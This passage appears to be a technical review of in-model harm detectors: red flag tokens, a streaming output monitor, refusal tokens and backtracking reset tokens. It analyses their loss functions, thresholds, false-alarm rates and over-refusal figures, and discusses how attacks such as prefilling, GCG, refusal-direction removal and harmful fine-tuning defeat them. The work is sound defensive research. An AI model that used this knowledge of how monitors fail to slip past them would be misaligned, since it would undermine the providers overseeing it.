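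The formula has almost the same form as the one Yuan and colleagues used to train a model to say "sorry" at every position of a harmful answer. The methods differ in what comes next. After "sorry", the model goes on to refuse, whereas after the flag it is supposed to continue the letter as though nothing had happened. A KL term trains it to do so:

D_after = KL( π(h from i onwards | x, h before i, flag) ‖ π_ref(h from i onwards | x, h before i) )

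Only the trained model has the flag in its input. The term is lowest when the flag has no effect on the words that follow, so it protects the wording of the rest of the answer. It also discourages a second flag, because the reference model gives that token almost no probability.

Xhonneux and colleagues point out that none of their loss terms makes a harmful continuation more likely, which should allow developers to combine the method with other safety training. But D_after doesn't make the continuation less likely either, because it preserves whatever tendency the reference model had to finish the threat after starting it.

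The last term covers a harmless request u and its answer y:

D_harmless = KL( π(y | u) ‖ π_ref(y | u) )

This protects ordinary users in two ways. It keeps their answers close to the reference model's, and it penalises flags in harmless text. The full loss, with the weights used for all three models, is

L = 8 · D_harmless + D_after + 3 · L_flag

For the letter with an offset of 16 and an insertion point of 40, the terms apply as follows.

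| Part of the training data | Loss term | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Letter before the offset | None | Nothing directly |
| Letter from the offset to the insertion point | L_flag | The neighbour, if the provider acts on the flag |
| Letter after the flag | D_after | The wording of the rest of the letter |
| Harmless conversations | D_harmless | Ordinary answers, and users who might face false alarms |

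A hypothetical case shows how the weights work against each other. Suppose the reference model gives the flag a probability of one in a million, and the trained model can't tell a harmful position from a harmless one. If each position counts equally, the weighted losses balance when the flag's probability is about 0.036 at both. That probability is low, but it is above the thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01 at which Xhonneux and colleagues count a flag as raised. These weights would therefore tend to produce false alarms on ambiguous text.

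The choice of harmless data could make this worse. The model could learn to link the flag to the harmless cues that Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers. The red flag training takes all its harmless conversations from Alpaca, which did little to prevent over-refusal in Xue and colleagues' tests. Adding harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones might help.

### Choosing the positions

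Xhonneux and colleagues tried applying the flag loss only at the sampled insertion point, but got better results by applying it at every position up to that point, which gives the model more freedom over when to flag. The drawback is that, without an offset, every harmful example trains the model to flag as soon as the user's message ends. The model hasn't written any of the answer by then, so the flag can depend only on the request. This makes the flag more likely in refusals too, although a refusal contains nothing that needs flagging.

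A minimum offset reduces this problem by delaying the flag until the answer is under way. Mistral had an offset of 16 tokens, and Phi-3.5 had none. The reported offset for Llama differs between versions of the paper. One table of settings lists 16 and another lists zero, while according to the main text Llama had an offset.

L_flag is lowest when the flag has a probability of 1 at every position where the term applies, and no other term lowers that probability in the same context. A model that fully minimised this loss would therefore write the flag at the first allowed position, not at a random one. The randomly sampled insertion point determines how far into the answer the model is trained to flag, and where its training on continuing after a flag begins.

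The distribution used to draw that point matters for the same reason. Xhonneux and colleagues tested a uniform distribution, which makes all positions equally likely, and a geometric one, which favours early positions. They chose the geometric one. In the 200-token letter with an offset of 16, uniform sampling would apply the flag loss to 93 positions on average. A geometric distribution with a 5 per cent chance of stopping at each position would apply it to about 20, so D_after would cover far more of the letter.

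With geometric sampling, the model therefore gets much less training in flagging late in an answer. Under the same invented figures, the flag loss would reach the 100th token in about 55 per cent of examples with uniform sampling and about 1 per cent with geometric sampling. This partly resembles the pattern that makes refusals shallow, but a model that has learned to flag early may also flag at later positions. Xhonneux and colleagues tested for this on long conversations.

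Another design choice concerns the information that the flag carries. In half of the cases, chosen at random, the researchers change the attention mask, which controls the earlier positions that each token can draw on. The tokens after the flag lose access to the request and to the harmful text before the flag. They can still draw on the flag, and the loss still compares their probabilities with those of a reference model that has the full text:

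D_masked = KL( π(h from i onwards | flag) ‖ π_ref(h from i onwards | x, h before i) )

To do well at this, the model has to store information about the harmful text in its internal representation of the flag. The aim is to keep the model from learning to ignore the flag when it generates later text. The researchers apply the mask only half the time to keep training stable.

This goal is compatible with the unmasked version of the term, even though that version trains the model to continue as though the flag were absent. A token can hold information that the model doesn't need when it also has the original text. It isn't clear how much the mask helps, since Xhonneux and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them from tuning the method thoroughly or testing its components separately.

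They trained each model on a single A100 graphics processor with a batch size of 64, and stored the changes in a rank-128 LoRA module. The method uses an attack only before training, to collect the harmful continuations, whereas most adversarial training searches for new attacks during training.

### Reading a probability or waiting for the token

A provider can wait for the model to write the flag, or check the flag's probability at each position and act when it passes a threshold. Waiting for the token works poorly when the probability is low. If the flag's probability is just over 0.001 throughout a 200-token letter, sampling will produce it in about 18 per cent of such letters. Greedy decoding will never produce it, because another token is always more likely.

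One remedy is to add a constant b, called a logit bias, to the flag's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If the flag's original probability is p, its new probability is

p′ = p · eᵇ / (1 − p + p · eᵇ)

A bias of ln 100, about 4.6, multiplies the flag's odds by 100. This raises a probability of 0.001 to about 0.09, so sampling would almost certainly produce the flag at least once in the letter. Greedy decoding would still produce it only where it was the most probable token.

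The bias also raises the false alarm rate. Suppose the flag has a probability of one in 100,000 at each position of a harmless 200-token answer. The flag would appear in about 0.2 per cent of such answers without the bias and about 18 per cent with it. A threshold of 0.001 on the flag's probability before the bias is applied would catch the letter every time and never flag the harmless answer.

Xhonneux and colleagues used a threshold because it worked well and was simpler to apply. Mistral's threshold was ten times that of the other two models, which suggests that a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Longer answers also give the probability more chances to pass the threshold by accident, so a provider would need to check the false-alarm rate on answers of realistic length.

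If the software only checks the flag's probability against the threshold, the flag doesn't enter the text, and the model writes its next token without a flag in its input. D_after trains the model on text that does contain a flag, so it doesn't directly protect the wording of an answer under the researchers' chosen method of reading the flag.

### How small the change is

*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025 workshop paper) describes the training as "marginally affecting the generated distribution". The text changes by only one added token, but next-token probabilities can change much more, because no KL term covers the positions where training raises the flag's probability.

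In the earlier example, raising the flag's probability from one in a million to 0.9 gave a KL divergence of about 12.1 at one position, with the trained model first. If the letter has 20 such positions, the total is about 242.

The total is much smaller for text that the trained model writes itself. Nine times out of ten, it would write the flag at the first of these positions, and D_after would apply from then on. The expected divergence from the flag would be about 13.5. So the method can greatly change a model's predictions along a fixed harmful answer while adding only one token to the answers the model writes. Papers that report a KL figure for this method should state whether it was measured on fixed answers or on the trained model's own text.

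The settings also include a cutoff of 0.15 for the flag loss, which may limit the change. If the cutoff applies to the flag's probability, training stops raising it at 0.15, and the divergence in this example falls to about 1.65 per position. If the cutoff applies to the loss at each position, the flag's probability reaches about 0.86, and the divergence is still about 11.5.

These calculations assume that the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions, which the loss doesn't ensure. An update that raises the flag's score also lowers the score of every other token, and lowers it most for the most likely tokens. For example, if two ordinary tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, an update that lowered their scores by 0.7 and 0.2 would cut the ratio of their probabilities from 3.5 to about 2.1. Real training changes shared weights instead of adjusting scores directly, so its effects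 are harder to predict, but the flag loss by itself tends to make the other tokens' probabilities more even.

This arguably matters little in practice, because the positions in question lie inside harmful continuations, which a safety-trained model rarely writes unless someone attacks it. If the provider is going to withhold the answer, slightly changing the wording of the threat does no damage. Low divergence matters most on harmless requests, and D_harmless, which measures divergence on those requests, has the largest weight.

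The argument is weaker where harmful and harmless text resemble each other. A model uses the same weights for both, and the researchers saw the flag's probability rise in refusals, which are harmless. The training data also lacks harmless answers that contain a false flag, because D_after covers flags in harmful answers and D_harmless covers harmless answers without flags. The model is therefore not directly trained to recover from its own false alarms. Benchmarks of ability and false alarms test the claim better than the number of edited tokens does.

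### What the provider has to do

Because a flagged letter still contains the threat, the provider has to check every answer and withhold or replace the flagged ones. It can do this only while it controls access to the model, so the flag offers no protection once the weights are public.

Many services show an answer word by word as the model writes it, so if the provider stops the answer at a flag in position 40, the user has already seen the first 39 tokens. Holding back the answer until it is complete avoids this problem but makes the user wait. A provider could instead delay the text by a fixed number of tokens, but this works only if the flag reliably comes before the harmful passage or soon after it starts.

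When a service lets users prefill the answer, the provider also has to check the flag's probability across the prefilled words. The model processes those words anyway, so the check adds little computation. Xhonneux and colleagues allowed the defence to use this check in their prefilling tests.

Some services show users the probabilities of ordinary tokens. If the provider only removes the flag from the list of probabilities, the rest will add up to less than 1, and users can work out how likely the flag was from the difference. To hide this, the provider would have to rescale the remaining probabilities.

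Because the check applies to each answer and not only to the request, it still works when a user repeats a request until the model complies. But repetition can also give the check more chances to miss a harmful answer. If the flag misses 2 per cent of harmful answers, independently each time, an attacker who gets the model to produce 16 has a 28 per cent chance of receiving at least one unflagged. Limits on repeated requests would therefore still be useful.

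A provider could instead run a separate classifier on each answer to detect harmful content. The red flag needs no second model, because the language model already computes the flag's probability along with those of all other tokens. The workshop paper also claims that using the flag together with a classifier reduces correlated failures, where both miss the same harmful answer. This is plausible because the two systems have different weights. However, the flag and the refusal depend on the same model, so an attack that disrupts the model's internal states could disable both. Xhonneux and colleagues report that attacks with full access to the weights can break the link between harmful text and the flag.

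For this reason, the paper recommends the flag as one of several layers of protection, and warns that developers might rely on it too heavily instead of removing dangerous abilities during training. It also notes that someone could use the same method for censorship. The loss doesn't define harm, so the model learns to flag whatever kind of text the developer puts in the harmful part of the training data.

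### Reflection after a flag

The October 2025 revision also lets the model respond to its own flag. It places worked examples (in-context examples) in the model's input to make the model reflect after it raises a flag. In the hedge example, the model might write the flag, recognise that the letter has become a threat, and suggest mediation instead. The provider could then give the user something more helpful than a blocked answer.

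In-context examples don't change the model's weights, so a provider could add or alter this behaviour without further training. But the examples have to overcome part of the training, because D_after trains the model to continue the harmful text after a flag, while the examples demonstrate stopping and reconsidering. They rely on the model treating the flag as a meaningful signal, and the masked-attention training may help with this.

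Reflection also requires the flag to be in the text, so a provider that only compares the flag's probability with a threshold would have to insert the token and let the model continue from there. The threat may also have begun before the flag, in which case the provider would need to remove that part or have the model write a new answer. Other methods train the model to restart in this way.

The revision also claims that the method transfers to languages that the models don't officially support. This is directly relevant to the argument that a detector inside the model should improve as the model's abilities do. HarmBench and Alpaca are in English, so a flag that worked in other languages would have to depend on something more general than English words. Training on D_harmless penalises false flags only on English conversations, so a model that flags harmful requests in another language could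 also flag harmless ones. A full test would therefore also need harmless text in those languages.

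## Red flag training measured against refusal and adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the red flag on Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5, using 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench's test set and 159 harmless prompts. They compared it with the models' original safety training and with CAT, which trains a model to refuse while its embeddings are under attack. They also tested a simpler flag that the model can output only at the first position of its answer.

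The researchers measured the defence success rate on the harmful prompts and counted any refusal or flag on a harmless prompt as a false alarm. To judge the text itself, they asked GPT-4o whether a response was the start of a harmful answer and, separately, whether it was the start of a reasonable one. Both questions concern how an answer begins, so this check could miss a letter that opens politely and ends with a threat to a neighbour.

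### Results by attack

The flag worked best against attackers without access to the weights, and it held up against prefilling and PAIR. The clearest failures came from attacks on the models' internal states. Removing the refusal direction defeated the flag on Mistral and Phi-3.5, and an attack on the embeddings defeated it on Mistral. Repeated sampling caused no comparable failure.

Xhonneux and colleagues also list GCG, which requires access to the model's weights, among the attacks that the flag doesn't stop very well. The flag-trained models still resisted these attacks considerably better than the original models.

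Red flag training failed after the refusal direction was removed, even though the team had used the same attack to produce the harmful continuations for training. The model learned from that text with its own activations intact, so it was never trained to raise the flag while the refusal direction was missing. ReFAT does train a model to refuse under that condition. If the flag partly depends on the refusal direction, one attack can weaken both the flag and refusals.

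The thresholds may explain part of the difference between models. A flag with a probability of 0.005 counts as raised on Llama or Phi-3.5, where the threshold is 0.001, but not on Mistral, where it is 0.01. A lower threshold might have caught more of the attacks on Mistral, but with more false alarms.

The flag fixed at the first position did almost as well as the movable one, except after fine-tuning. HarmBench's standard prompts are self-contained requests, so a model can often recognise the harm before it writes anything. If the provider reads the flag at that point, words the attacker prefills afterwards also can't change the reading. The similar results weaken the case for the movable flag, whose main advantage is that it can respond to harm in the answer. A better test would use requests that look harmless until the model starts to answer, like the programming-task attack that defeated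 Yuan and colleagues' simpler refusal training.

### Long conversations

Each training example contained a single request and answer, so the team also tested the flag in longer conversations. In one, the user asks about a planned picket line and a California climate law, gets two ordinary answers, and then asks for bomb-making instructions. The flag's probability stayed low during the harmless answers and rose sharply once the harmful one began, whether an attacker had prefilled the text or the model was generating it.

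This is encouraging for services where people have long conversations with a model. It only partly addresses the concern that the training teaches the model to flag early in an answer. In the example, the harmful text comes late in the conversation but at the start of the third answer. A harder case would be a long, useful answer about hedge law that turns into a threat after 150 tokens.

The change of subject is also abrupt, so the example doesn't show how the flag would work during a gradual shift, as in the multi-turn attack that Zhao and colleagues' refusal training often failed to stop.

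A provider also has to choose where in the conversation to read the flag. The model learned to raise it in its own answers, and the low readings on harmless text also come from those answers. A reading taken inside the user's message may mean something different, for example when a user pastes in a threatening letter and asks how to report it.

### Reattaching the flag after fine-tuning

The red flag has its strongest practical case where customers can fine-tune a hosted model. The provider keeps the safety training in a LoRA module, lets the customer fine-tune the model, and adds the module back before anyone uses the result. If Δ_customer is the customer's change to a weight matrix and Δ_safety is the stored module, the final weights are

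W = W₀ + Δ_customer + c · Δ_safety

Here c is the number of times the provider applies the module. The customer's training does not alter the stored copy, but the two changes can still interfere because both act on the same activations.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that reattaching the module after harmful fine-tuning gave a much better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than leaving it off, though a trade-off remained. The fixed-position flag did worse than the movable one in this test. This may be because harmful fine-tuning changes a model most in the first few tokens of its answers, as Qi and colleagues found. The provider can read a fixed flag only at the first position, but can also read a movable flag at later positions, which change less.

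A provider can also store CAT in a module, and combining it with the flag module improved robustness while maintaining usefulness. The combination is sensible because CAT makes the model less likely to write the harmful letter, and the flag gives the provider a chance to withhold any that it still writes.

Reattaching the safety module would be of little use if it made the model worse at ordinary customers' tasks. To test whether it did, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for one pass over GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and then added the module.

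| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 61.0 |
| After fine-tuning, module added once | 62.2 |
| After fine-tuning, flag module added twice | 59.4 |

The customer would keep nearly all of the gain. But the published margin of 0.1 points on each figure looks too small, because GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points at these scores. The apparent gain from one module and loss from two could both be noise. The scoring also accepted only answers in a set format, so part of the rise from 24.1 per cent probably comes from learning the format.

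Mathematics is also an easy test, because it rarely resembles the harmful text the flag is meant to catch. A customer who trains a model to summarise criminal cases or moderate abusive messages would be more likely to get false alarms. The tests also don't cover a customer who knows about the stored module and designs training data to interfere with it.

### Catches and false alarms

A fair comparison of the flag, the fixed-position flag, CAT and the combination needs each method's true positive rate, which is the share of harmful prompts it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts it catches. A higher true positive rate alone is weak evidence that a method is better, because a provider can raise it by lowering the threshold.

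When harmful requests are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most of a method's interventions are wrong. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a method stops 95 per cent of harmful requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 950 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than one in twenty of its interventions would be correct.

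A test with 159 harmless prompts can't rule out a rate that high. A method with a true false positive rate of 1.9 per cent would produce no false positives on 159 prompts about one time in twenty. To be similarly confident that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, a provider would need roughly 3,000 harmless prompts without a false positive. It would also need many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, like those in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

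The same problem affects small differences on the harmful prompts. With 159 prompts, a measured success rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, and a rate of 50 per cent has a margin of about 8. Running every method on the same prompts makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but gaps of two or three points are still weak evidence that one method is better.

### Two ways to succeed

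The defence success rate also favours the flag over CAT. A flag-trained model can succeed by refusing or by raising the flag, but a CAT model can succeed only by refusing. If a model refuses a share r of attacked requests and its flag catches a share q of the rest, its defence success rate is

D = r + (1 − r) · q

Suppose a flag-trained model refuses 40 per cent of attacked requests and flags 80 per cent of the others. Its defence success rate is 88 per cent. A CAT model that refuses 70 per cent looks much worse, although it writes half as many harmful answers. If the provider added an output filter that caught 80 per cent of those answers, the CAT model's rate would be 94 per cent. Comparing the flag-trained model with CAT plus a filter would therefore best isolate the value of the flag.

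The published comparison is still meaningful, because a provider that controls the output can withhold flagged answers. But the result describes a whole service, including the software that checks the flag. For someone who receives the model's raw text, CAT's refusals are the more relevant protection.

The threshold gives the flag another advantage, because a provider can tune it for each model, while CAT counts as successful only if a refusal appears in the text. The flag can count as detected at much lower probabilities, in many cases without the model ever writing it. Even if the probability stayed at Mistral's higher threshold of 0.01 throughout, about 13 per cent of 200-token answers would contain no flag. If the probability reaches 0.001 at only one position, the model has a one in a thousand chance of writing the flag there.

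The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about a detector that reads the model's probabilities, and much weaker evidence about whether the model will warn a user in the text or change its response after generating a flag. A fairer comparison would also measure the probability of refusal words in the original and CAT models, and set every threshold on separate data so that each method raised the same number of false alarms.

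The measure also counts some mistaken flags as successes. If a model declines to write the threat and proposes mediation, a flag on that answer counts as a success because the request was harmful. A provider that withholds flagged answers would then block the helpful reply. The risk is greatest for models trained without a minimum offset.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication by another group, no attack built to keep the flag's probability below its threshold, and no test on a model released in 2026. The lack of a targeted attack is the most serious gap. Attacks designed only to produce harmful text don't try to suppress the flag, so resistance to them is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who knows the flag exists. Lan and colleagues' results on R2D2 show how large the difference between new and replayed attacks can be.

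### A separate monitor that reads the answer as it appears

A provider could leave the language model alone and run a second model that watches its output. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built such a system, called the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). At each position i, it reads the request and the answer so far, and gives the newest token a score cᵢ between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the answer's harmfulness. The monitor stops the answer at the first position where

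(number of tokens up to i with c ≥ θ) ≥ k

The provider chooses the threshold θ and the count k. With k = 1, a single suspicious token stops the model from finishing the letter to the neighbour. A larger k allows more suspicious tokens before the monitor stops generation, which reduces false alarms but lets through more harmful text.

The number of marked tokens needed to stop an answer, k, can make a large difference. Suppose the monitor wrongly marks one harmless token in 500, independently each time. It would stop about 33 per cent of harmless 200-token answers with k = 1 and about 0.8 per cent with k = 3. Real errors tend to cluster, so the benefit of a higher k would be smaller in practice. The red flag test uses the equivalent of k = 1, because it counts a single crossing of the threshold as a raised flag, but a provider could require several crossings.

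To train the monitor, Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 requests and responses with a label on every token. They first tried to find the harmful words by comparing the probabilities from a safety-trained model with those from an uncensored version of it, and separately by asking a capable language model to pick them out, but neither method gave reasonable labels.

They settled on a cruder rule, in which a language model marks each harmful sentence and every noun, verb and adjective in it counts as harmful. If the letter said "Cut down the hedge or you will regret it", "hedge" would be labelled harmful as well as "regret". The labels are therefore better at locating harmful sentences than at identifying which words make them harmful.

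FineHarm also shows how much ordinary text a harmful answer can contain. In harmful responses to harmful requests, 46.0 per cent of the sentences and 32.8 per cent of the words are labelled harmful. The harmful words are spread fairly evenly over the responses, so a monitor can't just learn to expect harm near the beginning. The red flag loss, by contrast, doesn't distinguish the harmful words in an answer from the rest.

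SCM's training has three parts:

L = α · L_token + (1 − α) · L_whole + β · L_logic

L_token trains the token scores. L_whole trains a second scorer, which judges the complete response from its last token and which the provider discards after training. L_logic links the two, on the principle that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token:

L_logic = − log (1 − c_whole + c_whole · c_max)

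Here c_whole is the score for the complete response and c_max is the highest token score. If the whole response scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, this loss is about 1.27. Raising the highest token score to 0.8 cuts the loss to about 0.20. The loss is meant to help the token scorer predict where an unfinished answer is heading.

The logic term works in only one direction. If the response as a whole scores 0.1 but one token scores 0.9, the loss is about 0.01, so the term barely penalises a false alarm in a harmless response. Most of the penalty for such false alarms has to come from L_token.

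Li and colleagues compared SCM with existing detectors using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. F1 combines precision P, the share of a detector's verdicts for a class that are correct, with recall R, the share of that class that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table below shows some of the comparison figures as percentages. The last two rows both use a ModernBERT text classifier, the first on complete answers and the second on answers as the model generates them.

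| Detector | Text it reads | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Complete | 52.5 | 0.1 | 76.5 |
| Google Perspective | Complete | 60.5 | 10.2 | 75.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Complete | 82.7 | 2.3 | 90.8 |
| ModernBERT | Complete | 96.0 | 3.1 | 96.4 |
| ModernBERT | As it appears | 96.5 | 9.3 | 93.2 |

ModernBERT's false alarms tripled when it had to judge unfinished answers. SCM is meant to judge unfinished answers as accurately as finished ones, and it reached a macro F1 above 95 per cent after reading an average of 18 per cent of the tokens. That would be 36 tokens of the 200-token letter, or about 75 words of a harmful response of average length in FineHarm. The user would already have seen those words unless the provider delayed the text.

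The commercial services look weak here, but they may define harmful content differently from FineHarm's labels. Three of the detectors in the table, Perspective, OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard, also voted on the labels for some of the responses, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

SCM and the red flag can't be ranked from these figures. SCM's test set has about 2,900 responses, which makes its error rates more precise, but nobody had optimised those responses to get past SCM. The red flag was tested against deliberate attacks, but on a much smaller set of prompts. No published experiment appears to have run both detectors on the same attacked answers.

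FineHarm helps explain why the fixed-position flag came so close to the movable one. Harmful requests produced 98.8 per cent of its harmful responses, so a perfect detector of harmful requests would catch nearly all of those responses without reading them. But it would also wrongly flag the 37.5 per cent of harmless responses that were safe replies to harmful requests. Testing for false alarms only on harmless requests can't detect these errors.

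A separate monitor has a clear advantage when customers fine-tune the language model, because the fine-tuning can't change the monitor's weights. An attack that removes the refusal direction doesn't change them either. The monitor may still miss harmful text in a language or disguise that only the larger model can read, so a provider that can run both a monitor and a flag has good reason to do so.

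### Reading a refusal that the model doesn't write

Some detectors need neither a new token nor a second language model. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) relies on a model's tendency to give a refusal more probability after a harmful request than after a harmless one, even when it goes on to comply. Calculating the full probability of a refusal takes too long for real-time use, so the method uses the scores for the first token of the response, where words such as "Sorry" and "Cannot" rank much higher after harmful requests.

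A provider could apply the same idea to a longer opening, sometimes called prefix probing, by comparing a standard refusal with an agreeable start:

S(x) = log π(refusal opening | x) − log π(agreeable opening | x)

Suppose a user asks for the threatening letter, and the model gives "I cannot" a probability of 0.02 and "Dear neighbour" 0.6. The model will usually comply, and the score is about −3.4. For a friendly letter, the probability of "I cannot" might be 0.00001, which gives a score of about −11.0. A threshold of −6 would separate the two requests even though the model would normally answer both. The provider knows the words of both openings in advance, so the model can process each one in a single pass.

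This is a natural baseline for the red flag, especially the fixed-position version, which also uses a small probability at the start of an answer. If the existing refusal words provide nearly as much information, training a new token adds little at that position. The provider can measure the probability before any prefilled words, so prefilling doesn't affect it.

Harmful fine-tuning would probably disable the red flag, as it did with the fixed-position flag. A provider could instead measure how strongly the model's activations point in the refusal direction, but an attacker who removed that direction would disable this check too.

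A provider can also probe for a refusal later in the answer, though each probe takes extra computation. Qi and colleagues found that safety training barely changes a model's predictions after the opening, so the signal may be faint there in a conventionally trained model. Training a flag to appear throughout a harmful answer could give the provider a stronger signal at those positions. The most useful test would compare the two signals on answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful halfway through.

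## Tokens that choose a refusal, judge an answer or restart it

A red flag token marks an answer as harmful and leaves the rest of it unchanged. Other methods use a special token to choose between refusing and answering, to discard an answer and start again, or to judge an answer. A token at the start of an answer can be read right away but can reflect only the request. The user has to wait longer for a token at the end, but it can reflect the whole answer.

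The table shows what a model would learn to write when a user asks for the 200-token threatening letter, assuming a 30-token refusal and a reset after 40 tokens.

| Special token | Letter tokens kept | Tokens added | What the user receives | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token at the start | 0 | 31 | A refusal | Hides the token and may set a threshold for it |
| Reset token partway through | 40, later deleted | 31 | A refusal | Deletes everything up to the token |
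| Verdict after each reasoning step | 0 | The reasoning, its verdicts and the refusal | A refusal | Hides anything marked unsafe |
| Tag at the end | 200 | 1 | The letter, unless the provider blocks it | Reads the tag and blocks the letter |

Only the tag at the end fits the definition of minimal-change training, because it keeps the letter. The other methods still train the model to refuse, but their tokens give more control over when it refuses.

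### A refusal token before the answer

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put a "refuse" token in front of every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token in front of every other answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the model writes one of these tokens first and usually continues accordingly. A provider can leave the choice to the model or apply a rule:

refuse if π(refuse | x) > T

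Suppose the refuse token has a probability of 0.9 for the threatening letter, 0.3 for a stern complaint about the hedge and 0.02 for a friendly note. If the model samples its first token, it will refuse the complaint about three times in ten. With the threshold T at 0.5, it will always answer the complaint, and with T at 0.2, it will always refuse. The provider can change T without retraining the model.

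To pick a threshold, Jain and colleagues ran the model on labelled requests and read only the first token, which takes much less computation than generating and judging full answers. The refusal token's probability is a poor guide to how often the model refuses, with an average gap of 0.27 between the predicted and actual refusal rates. Dividing the token scores by 2 before converting them into probabilities reduced the gap to 0.23. If "refuse" and "respond" were the only options, this adjustment would turn a probability of 0.9 into 0.75. Because the remaining gap is large, a provider should choose the threshold from measured error rates.

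They fine-tuned the Llama-3 8B base model on general conversations and about 10,000 refusals. The refusals covered five kinds of request, including unsafe ones, incomplete questions and tasks the model couldn't do. Some runs added about 1,000 answers to contrast questions, which resemble questions a model should refuse but are fine to answer. The table shows refusal rates in per cent, with no threshold applied.

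| Training data | Special tokens | Contrast questions refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversations only | None | 1.3 | 55.2 |
| With refusals | None | 31.8 | 99.2 |
| With refusals | Refuse and respond | 32.9 | 99.5 |
| With refusals and contrast answers | None | 18.2 | 99.2 |
| With refusals and contrast answers | Refuse and respond | 13.3 | 99.5 |
| With refusals and contrast answers | Respond, and one refuse token per category | 11.6 | 99.2 |

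The tokens reduced over-refusal only when the training data included contrast answers, and those answers made more difference than the tokens did. The fall from 18.2 to 13.3 per cent amounts to about 19 fewer refusals on the 379 contrast questions. Every model trained on refusals turned down nearly all the unsafe requests, so we can't tell from these figures whether the tokens improve safety.

Changing the threshold affects both kinds of error. With a single refuse token and a threshold of 0.1, the model refused 22.8 per cent of the contrast questions, up from 13.3 per cent. Separate tokens allowed Jain and colleagues to lower the threshold for only the two categories that the model refused least often. Refusals in those categories rose from about 85 per cent to 90.1 and 93.6 per cent, while refusals of contrast questions barely changed.

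The tokens also made the model's decisions more consistent. When each question was sampled five times, the model made the same choice every time for 87 per cent of questions with the tokens and 81 per cent without them. A fixed threshold would make the first token the same on every attempt, but the text after it could still vary. In testing, the model answered after 29 of 1,048 refuse tokens, often with a disclaimer first, and refused after 46 of 323 respond tokens.

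The main experiments don't include attacks. Jain and colleagues warn that a user who could insert the respond token might override the model's choice, so a provider has to keep that token out of users' text. Prefilling ordinary words could also bypass the choice, because those words take the position where the token would have gone. As with the fixed-position red flag, the provider could read the token's probability before adding the prefilled words and send a refusal itself. Inserting the refuse token before "Dear neighbour" might not be enough, since the model could still continue the letter.

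### Starting again after a reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, train a model to write a reset token when its answer has become unsafe, and then to write a safe answer. The provider deletes everything up to the token. In the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, the loss on safety examples is

L_reset = − log π(reset, r | x, h₁ … h_k) − log π(r | x)

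This is close to the loss for Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples, with a reset token added before the refusal r. The harmful opening is again only context. The token lets the provider delete that opening, which would remain in an answer that merely changed course. Zhang and colleagues also chose the break point more carefully, trying random openings of the harmful answer until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, classified one as unsafe, so that the reset would follow some evidence of harm.

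Their training data contained 12,260 pairs of answers for general helpfulness and 1,367 for safety. They kept only safety pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which removed about 90 per cent of the original safety data. In early tests, equal amounts of helpfulness and safety data made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

The second stage uses DPO, with two kinds of comparison:

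| Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Harmful opening, reset, safe answer | The full harmful answer |
| The full safe answer | Safe opening, reset, harmful answer |

The two answers in each comparison share an opening, so the probability of that opening cancels out of the DPO margin. The comparisons directly train what the model does after the opening, but not how likely it is to begin a harmful letter.

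They may also be a weak way to discourage needless resets. A rejected answer that starts safely and then resets also ends in harmful text, so the model can learn to avoid the harmful text without learning that the reset was a mistake. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a comparison in which both answers were safe, which would have isolated the effect of the reset.

The results are for 1,033 harmful prompts with greedy decoding. The standard models went through the same two training stages on the same data, but without resets.

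| Model and training | Unsafe answers (%) | Answers with a reset (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, standard | 10.8 | – | 5.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, reset, first stage only | 9.0 | 2.4 | 4.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, reset, both stages | 6.1 | 60.6 | 4.96 |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 5.2 | – | 6.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, reset, first stage only | 4.8 | 0.2 | 6.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, reset, both stages | 1.5 | 49.9 | 7.12 |

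The first stage alone achieved little because the models rarely reset. After DPO, Llama reset in half of its answers. Many of these resets were probably unnecessary, since the standard model had answered unsafely only about 5 per cent of the time. In one example, the model declined to write a guide to spreading fake news, reset, and declined again.

On these harmful prompts, resetting added an average of one second before the first token that the user could keep, and cut useful tokens per second by about 12 per cent. A logit bias of −5 on the reset token removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety, but a bias of −20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. But for a service that must not show any text that is later deleted, the wait would be longer than these figures indicate, because the provider can't rule out a reset until the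 answer is complete.

### Attacks on the reset token

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the models after both stages of training. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the share of the reset-trained Llama's answers that contained a reset.

| Attack | Gemma, standard | Gemma, reset | Llama, standard | Llama, reset | Llama answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 | 2.6 | 98.9 |
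| GCG | 77.0 | 32.0 | 62.5 | 16.5 | 69.0 |
| AutoDAN | 82.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 37.0 | 84.5 |
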